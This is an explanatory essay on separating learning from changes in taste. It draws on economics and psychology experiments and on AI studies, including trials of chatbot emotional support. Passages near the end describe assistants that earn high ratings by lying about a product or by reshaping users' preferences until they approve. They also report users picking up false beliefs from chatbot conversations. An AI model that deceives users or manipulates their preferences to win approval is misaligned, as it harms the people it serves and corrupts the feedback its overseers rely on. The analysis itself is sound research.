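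The researchers counted a *choice reversal* when someone bought more of fruit A than fruit B in one round and more of B than A in a later one. After the fifth round, the chance of a reversal fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each further round. Reversals are hard to detect before then, because people have made few earlier choices to contradict. In 21% of all choices, people bought a good even though a better one they had already tried was on sale, though the better one was usually worth less than 10 points more. Mistakes like these caused some of the reversals, and they can do so even when a person's tastes stay the same.

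Choices became steady well before people knew their tastes. Three quarters of those with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that actually was better. People lost little in this game, since those with 20 rounds earned 95% of the possible points in the last round, but the fruits' values were close together. The researchers suggest that losses could be larger for houses, jobs or life partners, which are hard to sample.

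People also became too pessimistic about fruits they had not tried. They tended to buy fruits they overrated and discover their mistake, and to leave alone fruits they underrated. Their starting guesses were about right on average, but by round 20 their guesses for untried fruits were about 15 points too low.

If people on average like an assigned, untried option more than they expected, they break the averaging rule, but this is weak evidence that the experience changed their preferences. People who take first impressions at face value will produce the same result by learning. For example, a participant who knew that every fruit was worth between 50 and 80 would have raised a guess of 30 to at least 50 without tasting anything.

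Participants in this experiment chose for themselves what to try, and they learned exactly what a fruit was worth from a single unit. Real experience is less precise, and it can also change the person.

### A new telephone tariff in Louisville

In 1986 the telephone company South Central Bell offered households in Louisville, Kentucky, a way of paying for local calls that they had never had before. Miravete and Palacios-Huerta (2009) describe the trial in *Rational Attention in a Repeated Decision Problem*. In the spring everyone paid a flat $18.70 a month. In the autumn, households could keep the flat rate or switch to a measured tariff, which cost $14.02 a month, included $5 worth of calls, and charged for further calls at prices that varied by time and distance. The measured tariff saved a household money only if its calls came to less than $9.68 a month at the measured prices.

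About 30% took the measured tariff. The company had asked households in the spring how many calls they expected to make, so the researchers could compare these forecasts with the actual numbers.

| Average per household | Kept the flat rate | Took the measured tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly calls expected | 30.1 | 19.2 |
| Weekly calls made in spring | 44.0 | 23.5 |
| Weekly calls made in autumn | 44.5 | 21.3 |
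| Monthly bill in autumn | $18.70 | $21.16 |

The households that kept the flat rate made far more calls than they had expected, but they were right to keep it, because the measured tariff would have cost them about $15 a month more on average. Those that took the measured tariff predicted their calls better but still paid an average of $2.46 a month more than they would have on the flat rate, which means many of them made a mistake.

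Miravete and Palacios-Huerta (2014), in *Consumer Inertia, Choice Dependence, and Learning from Experience*, found that people generally matched their tariff to their use and corrected these mistakes even though the savings were small. Their earlier analysis, *Learning Temporal Preferences* (2002), found that households learned fast and responded to savings of about $5 a month, and that neither inertia nor impulsiveness explained their choices. Miravete (2000), in *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?*, used the same trial to dispute the common belief that people who prefer flat rates are irrational.

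This looks like learning, since people tried a tariff, found out what it cost them, and then switched or stayed. The conclusion is fairly secure because the researchers could work out from the call records which tariff was cheaper, much as the fruit researchers knew which fruit was best. Nobody can work out from records whether a person should prefer tea. Even with telephones, some people may have paid extra for the flat rate because they disliked keeping track of how long they talked, and researchers relying on the records would count that as a mistake.

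The trial is weaker evidence about what happens when people try something they would have avoided. The company let households choose the tariff, and those that chose it already made about half as many calls as the others. The trial does not show how a family that talked for hours every day would have adapted to paying by the call. The measured households made slightly fewer calls in the autumn, but they now had to pay for some of them, so the drop does not suggest that they liked telephoning less.

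The results also depended heavily on how the statistical model separated the effect of already being on a tariff (state dependence) from lasting differences between households. Miravete and Palacios-Huerta report that models that separate the two poorly can reverse the findings.

Studies of supermarket purchases face the same difficulty without a trial to help. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that people tend to buy the brand they bought last time. This pattern fits loyalty created by past purchases, a form of preference change, but not learning or the effort of searching for alternatives. Bak, in *Essays on Dynamic Consumers’ Brand Choice*, analysed purchases by 28,724 US households from 2006 to 2015 and concluded that they fit learning but not switching costs. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bak tested learning against switching costs, not against loyalty.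 Purchase records can help distinguish learning from loyalty because learning should matter less as people gain experience of a brand, whereas loyalty need not weaken.

### Leaving Facebook

Researchers can also assign people to go without something, such as a month away from a social network for a daily user who has never tried it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election.

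People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the experiment they used Facebook much less than the comparison group, and the reduction lasted. They also valued the site less, asking for less money to stay off it.

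Allcott and colleagues take the lower price as a sign that the usual measures may overstate how much people benefit from Facebook. That would follow if users had overestimated how much they would miss it. Suppose someone asks for $100 to give up the site for a month, and afterward asks for only $85 to do it again. They may have learned that they miss the site less than they expected, in which case $85 is the better measure of what it was worth to them all along. But the month away may also have weakened a habit. In that case the site is now worth less to them, and both prices were accurate when they gave them.

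The lasting fall in use is consistent with both explanations. People may have stayed away because they learned that life without the site is pleasant, or because they lost the habit and with it some of their desire to return. Staying away also keeps the habit from coming back. The fall in polarisation suggests that the month changed more than people's knowledge of how they like to spend an evening, although their political views may have changed because they saw different information.

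It would help to pay both groups to use Facebook normally for two months afterward. At the end, a learner should still ask for about $85, while someone whose habit had returned should ask for closer to $100. The experimenter could also ask people how they felt each day during the month away. A learner who had overestimated how much they would miss the site should be about as content on the third day as on the twenty-fifth, while someone losing a habit should feel worst in the first days.

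Later experiments also varied the length of the absence, but to study mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and others, 2025) compared people who left one of the sites for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left it for only the first of those weeks. Those who stayed off reported small improvements on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The comparison is between people who are still off a site and people who have gone back to it, so it doesn't measure how the length of an absence affects what people want afterwards. To study that, the researchers would need to ask both groups for their price some time after everyone had returned.

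### Temporary payments

Economists also test for habits by paying people to do more or less of something for a few weeks, then tracking their behaviour after the payments end. If past behaviour doesn't affect what people want, and there is nothing to learn, people should go back to their old behaviour immediately. If the behaviour is a habit, some of the change should remain and then fade.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song temporarily paid people to spend less time on social media. People continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which the economists take as evidence that social media is habit-forming.

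A learner could also respond in this way, after discovering during the paid weeks that an evening without social media is pleasant. How much people use social media after the payments end gives some indication. Suppose people cut their use by 60 minutes a day while they are paid, and are still 20 minutes below the comparison group in the following month. If the gap stays at 20 minutes for the next half year, learning explains it well, but so does a lasting change of taste. If it shrinks to 10 minutes and then to 5, a fading habit explains it better, unless people are forgetting what they learned.

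Announcing the payments early provides another test for habit. Someone who knows that using less now will make it easier to use less later should start cutting down before the payments begin. An early reduction would be good evidence of a habit, but the lack of one would prove little, because people may form habits without thinking about them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found signs that people pay little attention to how their present use affects their later use.

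### Five minutes with an unchosen partner

In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to talk about their feelings with either an AI or a stranger, regardless of which they preferred. Participants first recalled a recent emotional event, rated what they expected from each kind of partner, and said which they would prefer. They then exchanged text messages with the assigned partner for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, participants rated their partner and said which kind they would choose next time.

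Of the participants who talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. Comparing these percentages with each group's initial choices helps test whether talking to an AI made people want to do it again.

| Partner | People | Preferred AI before | Preferred AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

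Most of the difference came from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do so again. The share who preferred AI fell by about 17 points in the human group and rose by only 2 in the AI group. The two groups did not start out equal, possibly because people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner moved to the AI group and the researchers excluded more people from the human group for failed or very short conversations.

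The ratings suggest what people learned from the conversations. Beforehand, participants expected strangers to be much more judgmental than an AI, and this expectation was one of the two strongest predictors of their choice. Those who talked to a stranger rated the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental, on a scale from 1 to 7, than they had expected. Those who talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected. People who had wanted a human but got an AI rated its support after the conversation as highly as people who chose the AI had expected to rate it.

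These results favour learning, because five minutes is a short time to form a habit and people revised a specific expectation that had guided their choice. The evidence is not conclusive. The ratings also covered statements such as feeling close to the partner, which may reflect a new attachment as much as a corrected belief. Participants also answered immediately after the conversation, and Shi and colleagues mention that some may have picked a partner strategically, hoping to get the opposite of what they asked for.

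### Four weeks of conversation with an AI

To see whether such shifts last in ordinary life, Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial they ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. One group received a personal topic each day, another a non-personal topic, and the third could talk about anything. The researchers also varied whether people used text or one of two voices.

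On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could tick more than one.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
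| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. Preference for a human fell by 10.3, 5.4 and 1.5 points, respectively. After adjusting for people's first answers, the rise in preference for AI was significantly larger in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in preference for a human than the non-personal group.

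Members of the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, answered the same questions twice and lived through the same month of news about AI, but their answers hardly changed. General familiarity with the chatbot and noise in repeated answers therefore do not explain why people who had the chance to confide in AI changed their minds about it as a confidant.

Both learning and preference change would produce this result. People can learn what it is like to discuss a family argument with a chatbot only by trying it, not by spending a month on spreadsheets and recipes. A taste for confiding in a chatbot would also grow only in people who do it. The researchers did not include a group that confided in the AI only once or twice, asked for preferences only at the beginning and end, and did not check whether the preferences remained after the daily conversations stopped. The results therefore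 do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The fall in preference for a human doesn't show whether people's preferences changed or they only learned more about chatbots. People could tick both options, so learning that a chatbot is a good listener need not have made anyone untick the human. But someone who ticks only their favourite would stop ticking the human once they preferred the chatbot, even if they valued human company as much as before.

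Some participants chose to talk much more than the minimum, so comparing heavy and light users would mix the effect of the conversations with whatever made people want more of them. The analysis of the conversations' content has the same weakness. People were more likely to choose AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings (the odds about doubled with each standard deviation) or if they had often shared problems with it. These exchanges may have changed people's preferences, or people who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more and received more sympathy as a result.

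The groups also differed before anyone had followed the instructions, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in several hundred trials. The exclusions are a likely reason. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis covers 981, because the researchers excluded those who missed daily tasks, used the chatbot too little or did not complete the surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have dropped out, especially from the personal group. Those who remained would then be the most open to the experience, and the same assignment might have moved the others less or put them off.

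### Separating information from exposure

Comparing some exposure with none cannot separate preference learning from preference change, however carefully the experiment is run, because every conversation both informs people and accustoms them to the partner. Adding groups that receive the information and the exposure in different proportions avoids much of this problem.

One group could read an accurate description of such conversations, with examples from other people, and not talk to the AI. Other groups could have a single conversation, one week of conversations, or four weeks of them. Another group could have four weeks of conversations followed by four weeks without any. Preference learning and preference change predict different results across these groups.

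| Group | Learning from facts | Learning from experience | Taste that grows with exposure and fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Most of the shift | Little or no shift | Little or no shift |
| One conversation | Little more | Most of the shift | Little shift |
| Four weeks | Little more | Little more | Largest shift |
| Four weeks, then four without | Shift remains | Shift remains | Shift shrinks |

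Several processes probably operate in the same person, and comparing the groups would help to measure each. Suppose that preference for AI rises by 3 points in the group that reads the description, 6 after one conversation and 12 after four weeks, and that 9 of the 12 points remain four weeks after the exposure ends. Facts then account for about 3 points and first-hand experience for 3 more. Longer exposure adds another 6, of which 3 disappear after it ends, which suggests a taste that fades. The other 3 could come from slow learning or from a lasting change of taste, as with the two similar tea drinkers.

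Asking about enjoyment can help with those last points. Before each conversation, participants would say how much they expected to enjoy it, and afterwards how much they did. A slow learner would enjoy the conversations about as much in the first week as in the fourth, but their forecasts would start too low and catch up. For someone acquiring a taste, enjoyment itself would rise. The researchers would have to keep the chatbot the same throughout, with no memory of earlier conversations, because otherwise enjoyment might rise as the chatbot got better at talking to that person. Getting better at using a chatbot would also raise people's enjoyment, so a comparison with people who practised on non-personal topics would be useful.

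The group that stops after four weeks is the hardest to run. Researchers can't stop participants from opening a chatbot at home, and those who have acquired the strongest taste for it are the most likely to do so. Researchers could pay participants to stay away, as in the Facebook experiment, and analyse everyone as part of the group they were assigned to, including those who used the chatbot anyway.

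Such a trial would also have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% choosing AI after one week and 43% after four, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 580 people in each group. The 28-day trial had roughly 330 people for each topic. With five groups, the researchers would need almost 3,000 people to finish, and if they lost the same share of participants as the 28-day trial did, they would have to enrol about 7,500.

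## Asking people whether they endorse the change

The 28-day trial could not show whether the people who became more willing to confide in a chatbot had learned something or whether their preferences had changed. A researcher could ask them whether the change was for the better.

The argument for asking is that people know things about their own history that a record of their choices leaves out. Someone who has learned should be able to say what they found out, and should approve of the result because they are now better at getting what they wanted all along. Someone whose tastes changed without learning has no discovery to describe, and may regret the change if advertising or habit caused it, as many smokers regret having started.

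Researchers can treat a person's approval of a change as evidence that the person learned, or as a sign that the change was acceptable whatever caused it. The businessman who turned to charity after a plane crash may be glad of the change without having learned anything. Someone who learns that they can't tell their favourite expensive wine from a cheap one may wish they had never found out.

### Which question to ask

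The coffee drinker in story A had misjudged tastes that stayed the same, while the one in story B had a preference that changed from coffee to tea. The table shows how an honest person with a perfect memory would answer after switching to tea.

| Question | Story A (learned) | Story B (changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer tea now? | Yes | Yes |
| Are you glad you no longer order coffee? | Yes | Yes |
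| Were your old coffees a mistake, given what you liked then? | Yes (0.4 against 0.6 for tea) | No (0.7 against 0.5 for tea) |
| Do you enjoy your morning drink more than you used to? | Yes (0.6 against 0.4) | No (0.6 against 0.7) |

The first two questions don't distinguish learning from change here, although they are the natural ones to ask. The third works better because a learner should say "I was wrong", while a changed person should say "I was right then, but I'm different now". The fourth depends on the numbers. For example, if tea had risen to 0.8 in story B, the person in that story would also enjoy their mornings more than before.

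People may not remember how much they enjoyed coffee last year. If they judge their old coffees by their present taste, they will call those coffees mistakes whether their taste changed or they only learned what they had liked all along.

### The person who answers has changed

The main objection to retrospective endorsement is that anyone whose preferences changed will judge the change by their new preferences. They may therefore approve of it, just as people who only learned that they had been mistaken may approve. Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her health, would probably approve, and she can no longer be asked as she was when she gave the first instruction.

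People's approval of a change in their preferences is less informative the more complete the change is. A smoker who wants to quit still has some preference that the habit did not change, and can object to smoking because of it. Someone whose preferences had all changed together would have no basis for objecting. Regret is therefore usually more informative than approval, though it also depends on when people are asked. A man fighting his alcohol addiction may regret his drinking in the morning and defend it in the evening.

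An approving answer should change an observer's mind only as far as learners give it more often than changed people do.

### Reconsidering a choice after a few minutes

The objection is weaker when people judge a choice minutes after making it, because their tastes have had little time to change. Several experiments have used this short gap to test whether people regard certain choices as mistakes.

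They began with an argument between Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's *sure-thing principle* is that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. In the earlier choice between a 25% chance of €30 and a 20% chance of €40, drawn with tickets numbered 1 to 100, tickets 26 to 100 win nothing either way. Under the principle, people should make the same choice if those tickets instead pay €30 either way. But many people who gambled on the €40 then switch to the €30, which has become certain. When Allais put problems like these to Savage in 1952, Savage broke his own principle. He thought it over, changed his choices, and concluded that he had made an error.

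Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of the problem, showed each an argument against the choices they had made, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common response. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

In a later repetition, 147 people were paid for one of their choices, picked at random. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it in the usual way.

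| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched as the argument recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle | For it | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Followed the principle | Against it | 87 | 31 (36%) |

Sixty people broke the principle before the arguments and 61 afterwards. Noise does not explain the switches in the second row. If people had answered at random the second time, they would have broken the principle in either direction about equally often, but 31 moved to the pattern that Allais defended and only 2 to the opposite one.

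A researcher who had shown people only Savage's argument would have seen half of the violators revise their choices, and might have concluded that their first choices were mistakes. But the second row shows that people also revise choices that followed the principle, so revising a choice after hearing one side is weak evidence that it was a mistake. However, Savage's argument persuaded most of the people who had broken the principle in the opposite direction, and nobody has tried to justify that pattern, so those choices probably were errors.

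In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first paid people to report which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had picked, the researchers pointed out the conflict. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, or do nothing.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, about 83% of people wanted to follow Savage's principle, and 75% of those went on to break it. Of the people who contradicted themselves this way, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle, and the rest apparently did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most violations are mistakes. The results support this for the people who revised, since about twice as many changed their choices as gave up the principle, but about half of the conflicts remain unexplained.

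People also approve of rules too readily. Nielsen and Rehbeck included control rules with no particular appeal in their list, and 35.5% of people picked at least one of them. Only 39.1% picked all six real rules and none of the controls. Studies that ask people whether they endorse a change need a similar check, such as asking about a change that never happened.

The result for Savage's principle has not held up well. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that adding or removing an option nobody picks should not change the choice. They found no such evidence for the independence rule, which corresponds to Savage's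 principle.

There was also none for first-order stochastic dominance, the rule against taking a gamble when another is plainly better. Hardly anyone would prefer the worse gamble on reflection, so people who don't revise that choice have probably failed to see the problem. Bayle and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the more demanding rules. A person's refusal to revise therefore doesn't show that the first choice reflected what they really wanted.

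Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) applied the method to retirement investing in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices, showed them where the choices conflicted, and let them reconsider. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the rules. But a student can resolve a conflict by changing either answer, and one who wants to look sensible may change whichever is easier. Greater consistency therefore does not show that students kept the answers closer to their real attitudes to risk.

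### Current and former patients

Over months or years, tastes have time to change, and the objection returns in full. Some medical conditions help here, because people enter them and later leave. A colostomy brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), who included Peter Ubel, compared current patients, former patients and members of the public in *Misremembering Colostomies?*

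Researchers often measure how people value living with a health condition by asking how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with it. Someone who answers eight values a year with the condition at 0.8 of a healthy year.

Current patients rated life with a colostomy higher than the public did, but former patients rated it lower than current patients did, closer to the public's ratings. Preference learning could explain the gap between current patients and the public, since patients know what life with a colostomy is like and the public can only imagine it. But former patients know too, so on this explanation they should have agreed with current patients.

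The public's ignorance therefore can't fully explain the gap. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, as the paper's title suggests. Or patients' tastes may adapt to the condition and change back when it ends, in which case both groups are right about themselves. Current patients may also see their condition more favorably because they cannot change it.

The groups also differ in a way unrelated to memory or taste, because people whose colostomies were later reversed may have known from the start that the colostomy was temporary. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed patients after bowel surgery and found that those with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives over time than those who could expect a reversal. Some former patients may never have adapted as the permanent patients did, in which case their reports of a worse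 experience would be accurate.

John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 ranking two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Current patients remember life before the operation, and former patients remember life with the bag, so both groups qualify. But they disagree, and experience alone does not decide whose judgment to use when people's answers depend on their current state. Someone who says after a year that they are glad of a change may be in the same position as the current patients. Their approval shows that the new life suits the person they are now, but they might withdraw it if the change were reversed.

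### Approving a choice one never made

People can also give sincere reasons for preferences they did not have. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

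People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes by pointing to features that only that face had. This effect, called *choice blindness*, also occurs with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked.

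This weakens the idea that we can recognise learners by whether they have reasons. Some of these participants had reasons even though they had neither learned anything nor changed their minds before the swap. An assistant could accidentally produce the same effect by recording a user's preference wrongly and then asking, "You prefer morning meetings, don't you?"

Presenting a rejected option as the person's own choice can also create a preference for it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose again from the same pairs of faces. People were more likely to pick a face they had first rejected if it had been presented to them as their choice. Asking people whether they endorse a preference may therefore strengthen it.

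The evidence has limits. The faces mattered little to the participants, whereas nobody would accept the wrong spouse or career in this way. Some pairs may have been about equally appealing, so participants lost nothing by accepting the other face. Some people may have noticed a swap and kept quiet out of politeness. Missing a swapped card seconds after choosing it is also a different error from misjudging a change that took years. The experiments show that people can confidently give a made-up explanation, but not how often they do so when explaining real changes in their lives.

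### Feedback after the consequences

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train assistants on people's ratings. In standard RLHF, a person rates an answer before learning its consequences, so the rating depends on what the assistant led them to expect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing evaluators a simulation of the likely consequences before asking for a rating.

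Suppose a customer wants a television with a particular feature. A set with the feature is worth 8 to them, and the one in stock, which lacks it, is worth 3. If an assistant falsely says the set in stock has the feature, the customer gives it a rating of 8 before delivery. If it honestly recommends a different set worth 6, it gets a 6. Training on these ratings rewards the lie. If the customer sees what happens after delivery before giving a rating, the lie gets a 3 and the honest recommendation gets a 6, so training rewards honesty.

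Liang and colleagues tested the method in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, and found that the resulting assistants served users much better than assistants trained with ordinary RLHF. They also argue that simulating outcomes helps even when the AI system itself predicts them, because the evaluator no longer has to rely on expectations shaped by the AI's answer.

Hindsight feedback works well for correcting false beliefs, but it takes the customer's tastes as given, so it doesn't protect against an assistant that changes what people want. Suppose an assistant talks the customer out of caring about the feature and into wanting a huge screen. The set that was worth 3 to them may now be worth 7, and they will still say so after delivery. Hindsight feedback would then score this assistant above the honest one, 7 to 6.

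### Endorsement as a constraint on AI systems

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make retrospective endorsement a formal requirement. They let an AI system try to improve a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change the person, and "reflective endorsement" is one of five such limits. Write τ for the whole course of the interaction, including what happened and how the person's preferences and beliefs moved. Write θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. The constraint is

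D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ when they look back from θ_T. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The tolerance ε_refl sets how much dissatisfaction is acceptable.

The main objection applies directly because the person's final preferences set the standard. The assistant that soothed Alice satisfies the constraint if she ends up content. A system could also satisfy it by changing the person until they approve, which may be easier than serving them well. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on when the evaluation happens, and mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. They leave open how to obtain the person's judgment and which parts of the past it should cover.

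Two of their other limits cover some of what endorsement misses. "Epistemic integrity" requires that a system not increase, on average, the factual errors behind someone's preferences, which would rule out comforting Alice with a falsehood. "Bounded influence" limits how far preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The television customer's new desire for a huge screen might exceed that limit even if the customer is satisfied.

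These limits depend on the distinction that endorsement was supposed to provide. The model keeps preferences separate from beliefs, so a person can learn a great deal about the world without using up the allowance for influence. But its beliefs are about the person's surroundings, and it doesn't separately represent beliefs about one's own tastes. It would probably record a change in preferences for the coffee drinker in story A, who discovers that they had always liked tea more. The system also has to infer both beliefs and preferences from behaviour, feedback and language, which can be the same in both stories.

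### Voiced regret in chatbot conversations

Researchers can also look for people who reject a change without being asked about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the team work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and another classified the rest, so that nobody had to read users' messages.

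One category covered people who had taken on a value from the AI and then rejected it. The classifier's instructions required clear evidence, within the same conversation, that the user had adopted a value or moral stance from the exchange and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. Someone who said the assistant had convinced them of a view they now realised they didn't hold would count, but not someone who regretted an action only because it turned out badly. If the evidence was unclear, the classifier had to return "Unknown".

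Sharma and colleagues found no case that met this definition, but they did find regretted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270. Most involved people who sent a message the AI had drafted and then felt it did not sound like them.

Finding zero cases in 1.5 million conversations puts the rate of detectable regret below about 1 in 500,000. The rate of unwanted changes in values could be far higher, because the definition counts only people who object. The classifier's instructions exclude "genuine moral learning", where a user reflects on the AI's view and feels that it represents their own values. This is reasonable because people do learn from conversations, but a user whose values the AI had thoroughly changed would also feel that the new values were their own, so the classifier would exclude them too.

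The paper's results on false beliefs suggest how much the requirement for regret matters. For beliefs, the classifier could count a case if the user said they were now convinced of something false, even without regret. It flagged 0.048% of conversations, about 720. In the examples Sharma and colleagues describe, users took up conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or lost money, but most went on believing. Requiring regret for beliefs, as the researchers did for values, would have missed most of these people.

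User ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those where people had adopted false beliefs got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations with regretted values or actions got a lower share, but the classifier identified them partly by that regret. The classifier must have found some cases of regretted values in this sample, since a rating exists for them, so the zero applies only to the December conversations.

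Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they missed anyone who came to regret a change a month later, or who told a friend about it but not the chatbot. People may also not notice that their values have changed. The logs don't record what users valued before they started, or how their values would have developed without the AI. About 7,900 conversations showed moderate or severe signs that a user was handing moral judgments over to the AI, and these users rarely pushed back. Following up some of them after a few months would reveal more than searching a larger set of logs for regret.

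### Giving the reasons to people who have not changed

A researcher can make endorsement more informative by asking people which facts changed their minds and then presenting those facts to others. If the facts caused the change, they should also change the minds of people who have the same tastes and have not heard them.

Suppose 30 of 100 coffee drinkers in an office switch to tea over three months, and most say they learned that it helps them sleep. A researcher gives the same facts to a random half of 200 coffee drinkers in other offices and later checks that they remember them. If 34 of the informed group and 6 of the others switch, the facts had about the effect that the tea drinkers claimed. If only 9 of the informed group and 6 of the others switch, the facts explain at most a small part of the first office's change. The tea drinkers may have picked up the habit from colleagues and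 come up with the reason afterwards, much as people in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen.

The new group has to resemble the original drinkers as they were before they switched. People who sleep well have no use for the fact, so their indifference wouldn't be evidence about the original drinkers. Some discoveries also can't be passed on in words. Someone who has learned that they like celeriac can describe the taste, but other people have to try it to find out whether they like it too, so the researcher would have to give them some. A positive result also doesn't show whether the facts changed people's beliefs or their tastes.

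The test works only if people give specific reasons. If someone can say only that a chatbot "really understands" them, the researcher has nothing specific to pass on. Such a vague answer may mean that the person's taste has changed, or just that they are bad at explaining themselves.

### Comparing people in different states

The colostomy studies suggest a second improvement, which is to ask the same question of people who have never had the experience, people who are having it, and people who have stopped. In a study of confiding in a chatbot, each group could rate how good a month of it would be for a hypothetical person who feels lonely after moving to a new city.

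If current users have learned something about what they are rating, former users should have too, and both groups should rate it higher than people who have never tried it. If former users instead rate it about the same as people who have never tried it, current users' approval probably depends on still being in the habit. Agreement between current and former users would not rule out a lasting change of taste, but it would remove the worry that people approve only because they are still in the habit.

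People who chose to give up the chatbot were probably the least satisfied with it, and they may want to justify leaving. The comparison works better when chance or an outside event made people stop, as when an employer blocks the service or researchers assign people to stop, as they did with Facebook.

The other difficulty is that users may misremember how their conversations felt, which researchers can check by asking them to record it at the time. Suppose users rate a month of conversations 7 out of 10 on average, but after two months away they remember a 5 and say the month was a waste. Their low opinion then rests partly on a false memory, and reading their own notes might change it. If they remember the 7 and still think the month was a waste, forgetting doesn't explain the disagreement. They now care about something else, such as the friends they did not call, which current users may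 not be giving any weight.

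## Assistants that change what a person faces

In the experiments so far, researchers recruited people and assigned them something to try. An assistant that orders someone's drinks could do much the same every morning by ordering tea when they ask for coffee and noting what they ask for next. Doing so could also change their tastes.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour by looking for rewards that would make their actions in each situation sensible. Most versions assume that the person already knows what they want and acts on it, apart from random mistakes. That assumption fails when the person is still learning what they like or when their tastes are changing.

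### Helping a person who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that helps a person who is still learning. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly picks from several options without knowing how rewarding each one is. In the assisted version, each round has three steps.

1. The person asks for an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
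2. The robot sees the request and provides either that option or a different one.
3. The person experiences the result, which the robot cannot see.

How well each option suits the person never changes, so their requests shift only through learning or chance. Chan and colleagues measure success by *regret*, which is how much less reward the person and assistant collect than someone who knew the best option from the start would.

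If the person already knows what they like, the robot can provide whatever they have asked for most often, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the two continue. The same rule can fail when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose a person knows that half of their coffees turn out well and has never tried tea, which would turn out well 60% of the time. They always ask for the drink with the better average so far. If their first cup or two of tea is bad, they go back to coffee, the robot soon serves only coffee, and neither of them finds out that tea is better. An observer would see a brief interest in tea followed by years of coffee, and would probably conclude that the person prefers coffee.

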